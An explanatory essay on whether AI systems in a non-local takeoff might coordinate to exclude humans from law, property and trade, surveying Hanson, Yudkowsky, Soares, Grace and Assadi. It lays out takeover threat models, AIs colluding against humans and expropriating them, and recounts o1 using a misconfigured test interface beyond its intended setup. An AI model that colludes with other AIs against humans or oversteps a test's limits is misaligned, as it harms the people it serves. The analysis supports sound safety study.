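# Non-local AI takeoff and whether AI systems could coordinate to exclude humans from legal and economic institutions

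## Where the question comes from and what its terms mean

An AI takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the best-known version, one machine does this alone. In a non-local takeoff, many AI systems belonging to many organisations surpass humans together. These systems would have to trade with one another, settle disputes and guard against theft. They might do this under existing human law, or they might build their own institutions, in which humans have no claims, property or customers. Writers on AI have disagreed since 2008 about which is more likely.

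The disagreement began as a side issue in a debate between the economist Robin Hanson (2008) and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who worked on making advanced AI safe. They argued for several weeks that autumn on the blog Overcoming Bias, mainly about whether one AI, built by one project, could improve itself in a matter of weeks from something nobody noticed to something able to take over the world. Hanson put the chance of a hand-coded AI doing this suddenly and without warning below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Most of their discussion of what would happen to humans if Hanson was right, and no single AI pulled far ahead of the rest, came in the last week.

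### The exchange of December 2008

In a summary posted on 7 December, Hanson wrote that small groups of humans cooperate through bonds that evolution gave them, but that these bonds do little among millions of strangers. Strangers still cooperate, he argued, because people dislike risk, because their values conflict mainly over resources, which fighting destroys, and because they have the intelligence and the institutions, such as property rights, to enforce deals that benefit both sides. He applied this to the future he thought most likely, an economy of "ems", human minds copied from scanned brains and run on computers. He argued that ems would not exterminate humans, mainly because doing so would threaten the institutions that keep the peace among ems.

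In the comments, Yudkowsky said he thought large economies depend on evolved feelings much more than Hanson allowed. In his view, a sense of honour and an internalised group morality make people keep agreements with their trading partners, and without them the economy would fall apart or spend vastly more on policing. He gave the example of Zimbabwe, where police stopped buses to collect bribes from the passengers. Truly selfish police, he said, would shoot the passengers and loot the bodies, unless they expected more bribes later from the same people.

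His other point was that even if no AI quickly pulls far ahead of the other AIs, the AIs together may still quickly pull far ahead of humans. If they lack any built-in care for sentient life, they would all gain a lot by coordinating to "simply write the statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans out of the system", and that coordination would be trivial.

Hanson replied that most economists, himself included, see coordination differently. He argued that if people were selfish, they would find it harder to deal with those around them, because evolved bonds now help with this. Large-scale coordination would be just as easy as it is today because it depends on institutions, so AIs would need to preserve those institutions too. Exterminating humans while preserving the institutions would be "far from easy". He also asked why an AI that nobody had explicitly designed to be friendly should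 turn out to be wholly selfish. In current vocabulary, an AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, without those goals being selfish.

Yudkowsky wrote about removing humans from a system, but Hanson replied about killing them. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for a 2013 book edition, has Yudkowsky saying that AIs could gain by eliminating humans, and omits the condition that the AIs lack care for sentient life. The difference between removing and killing matters for Hanson's reply because killing every human would be a large violent project that would strain any court or market. A rule that humans may no longer sue is a much smaller change, and would less obviously harm those institutions.

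A day later Yudkowsky restated Hanson's view. In his restatement, humans would live under a legal system that had grown continuously out of the present one, and AIs with arbitrary motives would be unable to coordinate against it "for fear of losing their own legal protections". Hanson's printed reply corrects several other things in that post but does not dispute this restatement. Hanson had written about damage to institutions, which is spread over everyone who uses them, so each user may hope that it will be slight. The restatement gives each AI a more personal reason for restraint, the fear of losing its own protection. The precedent argument is the claim that AI systems would not rob humans because each would then fear being robbed next.

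On 9 December Hanson took up the matter of policing in a post of its own, *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*. The title refers to the self-interested, calculating agent of simple economic models. Critics usually complain that such models leave out too much of human nature. Yudkowsky had complained of the opposite, that Hanson's AIs were black boxes much like humans, only cheaper and more numerous. Hanson found this odd. The agents in simple models live forever, have stable selfish desires, know everything and make no mistakes, so to a first approximation an economist cannot tell whether they are humans or AIs. A better model of AIs might add that they can copy themselves, keep backups, run at varied speeds, and buy or sell parts of minds. They might also reveal the insides of their minds to prove a commitment or an honest belief. (He saw a catch here: self-deception could move back into the process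 that produces the beliefs, and AIs might then have to supply audit trails.)

Hanson argued that economists "understand just fine" how selfish creatures can cooperate. Such creatures might spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more, and a global economy would survive. Hanson thought this point was important because it seemed to him to be why Yudkowsky feared even a non-local takeoff.

Neither of them put a number on "vastly" or "somewhat". The simple models are also weak evidence here because their simplifications, as Hanson lists them, include agents perfectly enforcing every deal, and enforcement was the point in dispute. Hanson notes that economists also study deals that may go unenforced, but he cites no result from that work. A commenter on *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* wanted "extremely strong arguments" before relying on inherited property rights for human survival, and thought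 economics was too closely fitted to actual human behaviour to supply them.

Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had the reason wrong. His remark about selfish humans concerned creatures whose attention is too limited to watch everyone who might betray them. An AI that can monitor all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code has much less of this problem. In that respect, AIs are more like economic agents than humans are. He feared non-local takeoffs because the AIs would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems".

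Sotala's account of the closing round omits this clarification. Without it, Yudkowsky seems to expect selfish AIs to cooperate badly, a view Hanson can readily answer. The clarification shows that both men expect AIs to cooperate well but disagree about whether humans would be included in the arrangement. Both also grant that AIs may be able to let each other inspect their minds. That ability helps either side's case, because an AI that can prove its intentions can promise either to respect the law or to join in changing it. If AIs became good enough at binding each other to agreements directly, they would also need courts less, and Hanson's reassurance depends on AIs needing courts. His printed reply to the comment addresses only whether economic models can capture improvements in minds, not the legal point.

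In another post the same day, Hanson gave a more qualified view of property than that AIs would respect whatever law they inherit. He wrote that nobody would enforce a system that granted most income to a few "ancients" left over from an earlier age, but that limited rights, to land or sunlight for example, would probably hold, "just to keep peace among future folks". Even unproductive ancients would then receive a tiny fraction of future income, which would be plenty to survive on amid such wealth.

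Yudkowsky asked Hanson to explain how, in the first case, a poor majority of AIs would come to reject the legal system, what they would be thinking, and how they would replace it. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. The question is awkward for him because if AIs can jointly stop enforcing large human claims, something must keep them from jointly dropping the small ones. Perhaps honouring small claims takes so little that nobody gains much by attacking them, but that is a different reason from fear of what would happen to the institutions.

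### Local and non-local takeoff

In a local takeoff, one AI project or system rapidly outgrows the rest of the world and can act without partners. In a non-local takeoff, AI capability outgrows human capability across many systems and organisations, none stronger than the rest combined. The precedent argument does not apply in the local case, because an AI that can defeat everyone else together has no peers to fear and little need for courts.

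The number of machines does not determine whether a takeoff is local. A million copies of one model that act towards the same goal count as a single independent agent, and the takeoff is local if that agent has no rivals of comparable strength.

Neither definition fixes a speed. Hanson guessed that the economy he foresaw would double every week to month, while the economy of 2008 took about sixteen years to double. Monthly doubling multiplies output about four thousandfold in a year. He still thought of this as growth of the whole economy, shared by many firms and systems. Yudkowsky said that a two-year takeoff would support his argument as well as a one-week takeoff. When Hanson objected that the world might have a year to destroy an AI that became visible halfway through, Yudkowsky answered that they were "still talking about a local foom" ("foom" was their word for a very rapid takeoff),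 and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that tabulates forecasters' views, quotes a later remark of Hanson's to the same effect. He said he never disputed that an AI economy would grow faster than today's, and that the issue was the growth of one AI system relative to the entire rest of the world. The table also separates locality from suddenness. It lists Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting one project to gain a decisive advantage without any sudden jump past everyone else, and Paul Christiano as expecting AI to improve itself explosively with no project getting massively ahead. *Foom & Doom 1*, a more recent defence of the single-machine view, predicts both suddenness and locality in "a sharp localized takeoff".

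A non-local takeoff could therefore still be fast or dangerous. If it were fast, humans might have very little time to adapt their laws, but the world would contain several powerful parties, each with something to lose to the others.

### Three ways of excluding humans

Exclusion here means that humans lose legal standing, property or access to trade while AI systems maintain functioning institutions among themselves. The term does not cover a war that destroyed every court and market, which would be a different kind of catastrophe.

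Yudkowsky's phrase about legal systems most directly describes a loss of legal standing, in which courts stop hearing human claims or AI systems move their dealings to tribunals where humans cannot appear. Humans may keep their houses and savings for years afterwards if nobody else wants that property, but they have no legal remedy if someone takes it. Killing a human might also carry no legal penalty, which is one way Yudkowsky's version of the threat could lead to Hanson's.

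Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent or fair payment, by force or by changing the law. It can happen even to people who keep full legal standing. A legislature can transfer their land, and a court can hear their complaint and rule against them. Hanson's claim about limited rights to land and sunlight concerns expropriation. He thinks AIs would leave modest holdings alone.

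Humans can also be bypassed in trade if they keep all their rights but have nothing that anyone wants to buy. Yudkowsky described this on 3 December, before the argument about institutions began. He wrote that even if diverse AIs could sell each other improvements to their minds, they could hardly apply those improvements to a biological brain. Humans would then be "like a country that no one can invest in".

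The standard reply from economics is comparative advantage, David Ricardo's result that two parties can both gain from trade, even when one is better at everything, if each specialises in what it does relatively well. Yudkowsky answered that this theorem implies unemployment should not exist, and that it exists because hiring has its own costs. An employer must train, supervise and trust a worker, check the work, pay taxes and obey regulations, and these costs can exceed what the worker is worth. For an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, waiting an hour for a human's answer is equivalent to a human waiting about six weeks.

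Sotala uses a formula from computing, Amdahl's law, to say how much such dependence costs. If a fraction $f$ of a group's performance rests on some capability, and that capability improves by a factor of $n$, overall performance improves by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/n}.$$

He gives no figures, but suppose AIs account for 90% of the time a production process takes and humans for 10%. If the AIs become a thousand times faster, the whole process speeds up only about tenfold, because the human steps take as long as before. If humans account for 1% of the time, it speeds up about 91-fold, and if they account for none, a thousandfold. A firm therefore gains enormously by removing its last human step, and it doesn't need any other firm's agreement to do so. Sotala connects the formula with a paper by John Storrs Hall, who argued that AIs would at first benefit from trading with the rest of the world,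 but that superfast AIs could at some point trade only among themselves and leave humanity's pace of development far behind.

This argument is about labour, and it is weaker for things that humans own. An AI firm can rent land from a human without waiting for the human to think. So a bypassed human with secure property could live on rent, as Hanson supposed, while one without property would have no other income. Hanson's institutional argument is a reason to expect humans to keep their rent, but not their wages. It depends on shared law, meaning that the same rules and enforcers settle disputes among AI systems and disputes between AI systems and humans. If AI systems had separate rules for their own dealings, they could leave human property unprotected without putting their own at risk.

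Writers on the question hold roughly four positions. Yudkowsky argues that AI systems with no built-in care for humans would coordinate easily and deliberately shut humans out. Hanson argues that AI systems would keep humans inside a shared law because they would rely on that law to keep the peace among themselves. Others think the outcome depends on whether AI systems have legal rights. AI systems would have a reason to uphold the law if they could own property, make contracts and go to court under it, and much less reason if they could not. The fourth view is that humans could lose their place without any agreement among AI systems, as one firm or government after another finds that it no longer needs them.

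## The case that AI systems would shut humans out

Yudkowsky's remarks of 2008 took up only a few sentences. He and others have since made a fuller argument, though its parts come from several texts. Put in order, the premises are:

1. AI systems become far more capable than humans.
2. AI systems can make and check deals with each other better than they can with humans.
3. What humans hold is worth taking.
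4. Humans can neither resist nor offer enough in trade to be worth including.
5. An AI that takes from humans does not make other AIs distrust it.

The conclusion is that AI systems will agree among themselves on who owns what and exclude humans from the agreement. This still depends on Yudkowsky's 2008 condition that the AIs do not care about humans, since an AI that did care might accept a loss to include them.

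To see how the premises fit together, take one AI deciding whether to join the others in dividing up human property. Let $H$ be the value of what humans hold and $s$ the AI's share of it. Joining has three costs: $F$, the AI's part in overcoming human resistance; $T$, the gains from trading with humans that it gives up; and $R$, what it loses if other AIs trust it less afterwards. The AI does better by joining if

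$$sH > F + T + R.$$

If humans cannot fight and have little to sell, $F$ and $T$ are close to zero. If the other AIs do not mind the theft, $R$ is too. The AIs deal easily with each other, so they can agree on shares without a war that would use up the gains. Humans cannot bid for a share because they cannot join those deals. The reason to expect most of this is that the AIs are more capable than humans.

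The costs have to be small compared with $sH$. If humans end up holding only a very small share of the world's wealth, $sH$ is tiny too, and even a cost that is slight in everyday terms could outweigh it.

### Why rival AIs might side with each other

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the argument is point 34 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. It concerns schemes that rely on several superintelligences, systems far beyond human ability, to keep humans safe. He wrote that humans cannot take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences, for example because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. If there were 20 superintelligences that wanted different things, he thought the "natural and obvious equilibrium" was that they would cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

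This version depends almost entirely on the second premise, about who can make deals with whom. An equilibrium is an arrangement in which no party can do better by being the only one to depart from it, and a situation can have more than one. If each of the 20 expected the others to punish any theft, including theft from humans, keeping human law could be an equilibrium too. In point 34, Yudkowsky states which outcome he expects but doesn't explain why the AIs would arrive at that one. A possible reason is that the line between AIs and humans is a focal point, meaning an option that parties settle on without discussion because each expects the others to, but existing law could also be a focal point.

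Even AIs with rival goals can have more reason to help each other than to help humans. Suppose two AIs each want all the world's resources, and humans will switch both of them off if they stay in charge. Each AI then gets nothing. If the AIs remove the humans and toss a coin for the world, each has an even chance of getting everything, so both prefer to remove the humans. They would be indifferent only if each disliked the other's victory as much as it valued its own, and goals chosen at random would rarely be so exactly opposed.

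But one AI could also side with the humans against the other AI, a third option that the coin toss leaves out. People have this option in mind when they propose playing AIs off against each other. Humans might accept a share of the world that an AI would consider small. If an AI could win with human help and give the humans a tenth of the world in return, it would keep nine tenths, which is better than an even chance of everything.

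The post *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* replies to such plans. It concerns AIs that are misaligned with each other as well as with humans. Its main argument is that powerful parties can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with weak ones, so their bargains tend to favour them at the expense of the weak, even when the powerful parties hate each other.

The post illustrates this with an invented story about a pre-industrial tribe whose territory is wanted by two industrial nations. The nations are old enemies and hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to lead one nation's forces into a trap if the other will protect the tribe. The offer is sensible, and the nation that receives it sincerely considers it. But before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its enemy many times, and during one argument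 it hints, to score a point, that the tribe dislikes the enemy. The enemy grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work. Eventually both nations know about the tribe's plan, and the enemy makes a counter-offer that the tribe could not match. The two nations then conspire against the tribe.

The story has an advantage over point 34 because it requires nothing exotic, such as AIs reading each other's code. AIs would almost certainly be able to talk to each other faster than to humans. But the tribe loses because its enemy can offer something better than the tribe's help. If the tribe had controlled the only harbour and could have denied it to either side, both nations would have had to keep bidding for access. Humans today own the chip factories, the power stations and the buildings that house the AIs' computers, which is much more like owning the harbour. So the alliance argument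 works only once humans have lost that leverage, and they would not lose it just because AIs can talk to each other faster.

A commenter on the post disputed the assumption that no AI cares about humans. The commenter argued that misaligned AIs are selfish and seek power, so they are also misaligned with each other. Partly aligned AIs would form a natural coalition around humanity, and the misaligned ones might then form a counter-coalition. Humans would then have advocates who could negotiate as quickly as the misaligned AIs.

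The post assumes that people have failed to solve alignment and are setting AIs against each other because they have no better option. Any of the AIs could help humans join the negotiations, but none has a reason to, since that would add another party to share with. This is a good argument against relying on AIs that nobody can vouch for, but it is weaker if training happens to leave some of them with partial regard for humans, even though nobody can prove which ones.

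### Whether human property is worth taking

One hope is that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers this with a calculation. Seen from the Sun, a planet of radius $r$ at distance $d$ covers a fraction

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2}$$

of the sky, which for Earth is about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of its income if it left a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault could afford to send you $77, but that is no reason to expect that he will.

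Yudkowsky calls this a narrow analogy, and it does show that being rich does not make anyone generous. But it assumes the sunlight is the AI's to give. If humans have a recognised right to Earth's sunlight, as Hanson supposed they might, the AI would have to take it from them. That would be like Arnault robbing strangers of $77, which he does not do, and the analogy does not show what the AI would lose by taking the sunlight.

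The premise also depends on AIs that always want more. Yudkowsky argues that companies have a commercial reason to build them. If OpenAI built an AI that went off to live in the woods with one solar panel, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. He adds that training on harder and harder problems tends to produce systems that push harder, and gives the example of OpenAI's model o1. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a secret text, but the program had failed to start because of a fault in the test set-up. The model scanned its surroundings, found a control interface that the testers had misconfigured, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

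That shows impressive persistence on an assigned task, but it is less ambitious than wanting the Sun's entire energy output. In a non-local takeoff, the number of AIs with ambitions that large would also matter. A few such systems might face a majority that wanted little from Earth and preferred a peaceful legal order.

### Whether humans could offer enough in trade

In 2008 Yudkowsky answered the argument from comparative advantage by pointing to the costs of hiring. His essay on the Sun goes further. It begins with an example in which trade helps both countries. Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. To make 30 of each on its own, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

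Trade benefits both countries, but it saves Freedonia only one hour. If Sylvania's land would save Freedonia two hours, and Freedonia could seize it without losing anything, Freedonia would gain more by taking the land than by trading. Ricardo's theorem compares trading with being left alone, so it does not rule out that one side could do better still by taking what the other has. Yudkowsky argues that nothing in the theorem implies that humans can produce more with $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence can. He also points out that horses went to glue factories after cars arrived, because their work did not always pay for their hay.

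Others think human labour would keep more of its value. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they could become more productive by specialising and trading with AIs. It presents this argument as plausible and supported by history, not mathematically certain. In a follow-up, *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) addresses one of the most common responses, that horses must also have had some comparative advantage over engines, yet their population collapsed. Being an imperfect substitute guarantees a worker some wage, but it may be too low to live on, and the worker earns a wage only if the employer has to pay for what it wants.

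Some people dismiss the idea that AI systems would trade with humans by saying that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks this underestimates ants, which could do plenty of work that humans would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or leaving the house when asked. A colony that strips a 1.5-kilogram animal in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, more than the roughly 50 grams of crumbs she estimates are on the floor of a small cafeteria. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if the food is sugar, and guesses that $5 would attract them away from foraging. Human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

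Grace says humans don't make this deal because they cannot tell the ants what they want or that they would give something in return. The ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. AIs will be able to talk to humans, so the main obstacle to trade with ants would be absent. She also thinks the less clever party can trade without sharing all of the other's concepts, since "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be enough to start with.

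Grace concedes that humans will at some point be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to humans, although she doubts that this has to happen as soon as AIs become powerful. She also accepts that a creature nobody can communicate with is useless in practice, so how humans treat ants is some evidence of how the powerful treat the useless.

Those who argue that AI systems would shut humans out can use both concessions. One argument in Yudkowsky's essay fits the first. Arnault won't pay you $77 for a cookie just because he wants one and you have one, since he can buy a cheaper one elsewhere. Similarly, once AIs can build something that does a human's job for less, the human will not win the work back by talking to them. Point 34 extends Grace's remark about ants that can't keep promises. Humans who cannot read an AI's code may be able to talk to it but still be unable to enter the deals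 that matter.

Humans with no skills at all could still offer to get out of the way. An AI would pay for that, but never more than it would cost to move them by force. So the value of the offer depends on how well humans can resist, and it falls as AIs grow stronger.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful. It uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents tend to settle into arrangements other than conquest, and that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. But these patterns hold among agents of comparable power, and the argument for exclusion concerns a time when humans are much weaker than AI systems. Being avoided or ignored would also protect humans poorly, because an AI economy that did either would shut them out of trade even if it never touched their property.

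### The mice and the hen

The fullest version of the argument is in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in an answer titled *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* They think it is hard to predict whether there will be several AIs of comparable power at all, since one might pull ahead, or several might merge or jointly build a successor. They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that distinct AIs do enforce property rights among themselves. Even then, they argue, two AIs could agree on what each of them owns, and not to touch the other's property without a deal, without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans, if the humans could not put up much of a fight.

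Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws put mice in charge, to show why ownership on paper would not help humans. The mice own most of the property and make the big decisions by running over a board marked with options. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans in this city would soon hold almost all the real power, and say that one can predict this without knowing when the revolution would happen.

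Humans start in a stronger position than the mice in the city. They build the AI systems, can switch them off, and begin with the courts, nearly all the property and the computers that AI systems run on. Unlike mice, they can also notice when someone breaks a law meant for their benefit, and sue. By the time AIs were strong enough to overturn human law, they might have years of contracts and investments made under it.

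Proponents reply that the city example is about the eventual outcome. The mice also begin with most of the property, and this does not save them. Proponents argue that if AIs find a legal system useful, they can write a new one that omits humans, however long they have lived under the old one. This reply is reasonable up to a point, but the example assumes what it is supposed to show. Everyone agrees that mice are helpless because they are mice. The dispute is about whether humans would become similarly helpless before AIs came to depend on the law.

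Small children with inheritances and very old people with savings are a closer comparison. More capable people manage their property, sometimes for decades, but the owners usually keep it. Proponents can answer that other people protect these owners out of affection, or because they expect to be old themselves one day. The second reason wouldn't apply to AIs, since no AI expects to become human.

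The fifth premise is that robbing humans would not make an AI look dangerous to other AIs. When a man takes eggs from a hen in his own barn, you don't conclude that he is a thief. Similarly, according to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AIs could violate humans' property rights and still respect each other's, without contradiction. They may also be able to inspect each other's minds to check whose property each one would respect.

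But the man owns the hen, and his neighbours agree that he does. If he took eggs from a neighbour's barn, he would be stealing from the neighbour, not from the hens. Nobody has ever recognised a hen's title to her eggs, whereas people do recognise human titles, and AIs that rented or bought land from humans would be relying on those titles. If one of these AIs then robbed a human, it would be breaking a rule that the other AIs had seen it follow.

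The hen shows that a creature can be honest with its own kind and ruthless towards others. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that all AIs would strongly prefer such an arrangement, since the alternative is to share a delusion in which slow, stupid primates control almost everything on Earth. That is a good reason for AIs to reject human ownership of almost everything, but a much weaker reason to reject human ownership of a little.

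In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive uses the precedent argument to deny that AIs would expropriate humans, even where doing so would be easy. If human holdings are small, even a weak fear of being robbed next could deter an AI from taking them. On the sunlight figures, taking Earth's share would raise an AI's income by less than one part in two billion. If the theft carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of the AI losing everything else it had, the expected loss would exceed the gain. The AIs would therefore need to be almost certain that they would not rob each other next, which is why mind inspection matters so much to the argument that they would shut humans out. Robbing humans would be far more profitable early on, while humans still owned much of the world, but they would also still have much of their power to resist.

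## The case that AI systems would keep humans inside a shared law

Hanson's reassurance depends on selfish agents being able to cooperate. Game theorists usually explain how they could by using the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets $R$. If both cheat, each gets $P$, which is less. If only one cheats, the cheat gets $T$, the highest payoff, and the other player gets the lowest. Each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet only once will both cheat and get $P$, when they could both have had $R$.

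### How selfish agents cooperate

The calculation changes if the players will meet again. Suppose each of them cooperates until the other cheats, and from then on cheats forever. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be the value to a player now of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is less than 1 if the player is impatient or if the game might end before then. A player who always cooperates receives

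$$R+\delta R+\delta^2R+\dots=\frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

A player who cheats gets $T$ once and $P$ in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\geq T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta\geq\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With $T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=1$, the threshold is $\delta=0.5$, where cooperating and cheating are both worth 6 in total. At $\delta=0.9$, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

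Neither player has to like the other for this to work. AIs that deal with each other many times a day and don't expect to die would easily pass the threshold. Fast growth makes the threshold harder to reach, because a player can invest the proceeds of cheating. In an economy that doubles every month, a fixed payment a month from now is worth half as much as the same payment today. AIs that met once a month in such an economy would be exactly at the threshold of 0.5, but daily dealings would put them far above it.

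A known end date is a more serious problem. Players who know which round is the last can cheat in it without facing retaliation later. Since both will cheat then anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the chainstore paradox. People do not always reason this way. When Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play a hundred rounds, the two often cooperated. But an AI that could see humans losing their power to retaliate would be in much the same position as a player who knows when the game will end.

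Medieval trade offers an example with many players. In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants from North Africa, the Maghribi traders, shipped goods around the Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports to sell them. An agent could pocket the money or lie about the price. The economic historian Avner Greif concluded from letters preserved in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue's store of old papers, that the traders shared news about agents and that all of them would refuse to hire an agent who had cheated any one of them. An agent therefore had a reason to be honest even with a merchant he never expected to work for again.

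Historians have since disputed how far the Maghribi traders also relied on courts. In Greif's account, the traders mostly hired each other and passed up business with outsiders that might have been profitable, so the system that kept members honest with each other did not include anyone else.

### Humans as retirees in a foreign country

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak, short, stupid robots that were easily killed and had no values of their own. He thought this was a mistake. If you had to move to another country, he argued, you would want one where people valued your skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. You would not look for a country full of stupid and sickly people, or choose one by how its residents answered a survey about their values.

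Hanson applied the same test to robots. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them to be capable and law-abiding, because such robots make good trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have few skills to sell and, like retirees choosing a country, will mostly need their hosts to respect their property. He thought humans could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to humans. In such a rich world, a modest "retirement income" would buy humans a comfortable, though not central, place.

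Retirees can look at how a country treats foreigners before they move there, and can usually leave if the treatment gets worse. Humans living among AI systems could do neither, so their treatment would depend almost entirely on Hanson's condition that the law be the same for everyone.

The philosopher David Chalmers had warned that powerful AIs with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson (2010) replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that large societies now prevent war and theft by relying little on empathy and much more on people's ability to make commitments and monitor important acts. He recommended that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances would include both, and that institutions treat the two as similarly as possible.

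In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposed strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations could use these contracts to save for later and to pay younger generations to keep up old loyalties. If courts enforced them for long enough, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear that other contracts would fail too. Hanson accepts that this might not work in every scenario. It would work best if AIs bought such contracts for themselves, because their claims would then be of the same kind as those of humans.

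A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* pointed out that humans could lose a great deal without anyone breaking a contract. In the reader's example, 100 trillion AIs might vote to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, because it corrodes metal and feeds fires, and charge anyone who still wanted it. The reader asked on what basis 10 billion humans could object, and added that hyperinflation would wipe out inherited wealth. Strict enforcement of contracts would prevent neither. Humans would also need limits on what a majority may change, and the AIs would need a reason to keep those limits.

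Another reader had asked why engineers who could make robots obey the law should not also give them other good values. Hanson's argument is meant to work even for AIs that obey the law only out of self-interest. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. This would help where AIs would otherwise gain by breaking the law. It would help less if AIs gained control over legislation, since an AI designed to obey the law could also obey a new law that took human property.

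### Why a majority would keep defending the weak

Grace at first found Hanson's view unlikely. She expected law to protect humans while AIs were about as clever as humans, but not once AIs were far more powerful. She changed her mind somewhat after considering what keeps law stable.

Her account starts from a world without law, in which no agent is stronger than all the others combined. The strongest coalition takes what it wants. The agents as a group would be better off if the fighting stopped, but whoever is on top at any moment gains by continuing. Law ends the fighting because a very large group commits in advance to side with the victim of any attack. A gang that robs a weak person then faces an opponent much stronger than itself. Because the victim's own strength makes no difference, the arrangement could protect humans who had none.

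Grace uses "law" only for this commitment. If politicians changed the statutes to allow theft from one nationality, she would count that as breaking the law, because they would be trying to gather a new majority to dominate a minority.

The commitment lasts partly because organising a defection from it is dangerous. Anyone who defects alone can expect punishment, so a plotter has to persuade a majority to defect at about the same time. That means approaching a great many people without the plan reaching anyone who would report it. Those approached risk punishment even for keeping quiet, which gives them a reason to report the plot. As the conspiracy grows, those outside it become more likely to notice it and take it seriously.

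Grace argues that even if a majority could rob a minority at no risk, many in the majority should still hesitate. Afterwards they would belong to a smaller group that had just shown that robbing minorities works. Everyone would expect the next attempt to attract support more easily, and many of the winners would have a significant chance of being in the next minority. Some might be confident of staying on the winning side every time, but there may not be enough of them to form a majority.

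Any agent that could not defeat all the others would face these dangers. But human law may also owe some of its stability to compassion and conformity, which AIs might not inherit to the same degree. Grace suspects that most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even if they could do it safely and everything would return to normal afterwards. If so, the safety of the elderly or the left-handed is poor evidence that law is what protects them. Conformity could make law more or less stable, since it discourages people from starting a revolt but makes them join faster once enough others have.

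To find out how much law protects people by itself, Grace suggests looking at groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities, certain foreigners and the dead. She thinks people treat these groups badly, but usually much better than they would without law. She says she has not looked into this extensively, so her view is still based mainly on an impression.

The risks of plotting in secret do little to deter people who act openly. In most democracies, a politician can propose a confiscatory tax and risk nothing worse than losing the next election. Grace can classify a law that robs a minority as a breach of law, but that does not make anyone punish the people who propose it. To protect themselves from open legislation, humans would have to rely mainly on the majority's fear of what might follow.

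Grace argues that three agents with half the world's power could organise a takeover much more easily than millions could. But if there were very many powerful AIs, organising them would be about as hard as organising people is today, no matter how weak humans had become. She worries more about an obvious line between AIs and humans, because each AI could use it to predict whose side the others would take.

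### The precedent argument

Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, bases his case on that fear of what might follow. His main example is Alaska, whose wealth outside federal property is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and could easily win a war against them. He thinks they don't partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because taking everything Alaskans own would destroy trust in property. Owners elsewhere would fear for their own holdings, and even those who kept everything would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

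Robbing humans could leave AIs with less to buy, which would hurt even an AI that was certain nobody could rob it. But this would happen only if other AIs took the robbery as a warning that they could be robbed too.

Guive accepts that the argument works only if switching to different property rules would cost AIs more than they gained. He considers three alternatives to the current rules:

- Property rights for a single superintelligence. This is a local takeoff, where the precedent argument does not apply. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI research feeds on itself without needing more chips, at 5–10%.
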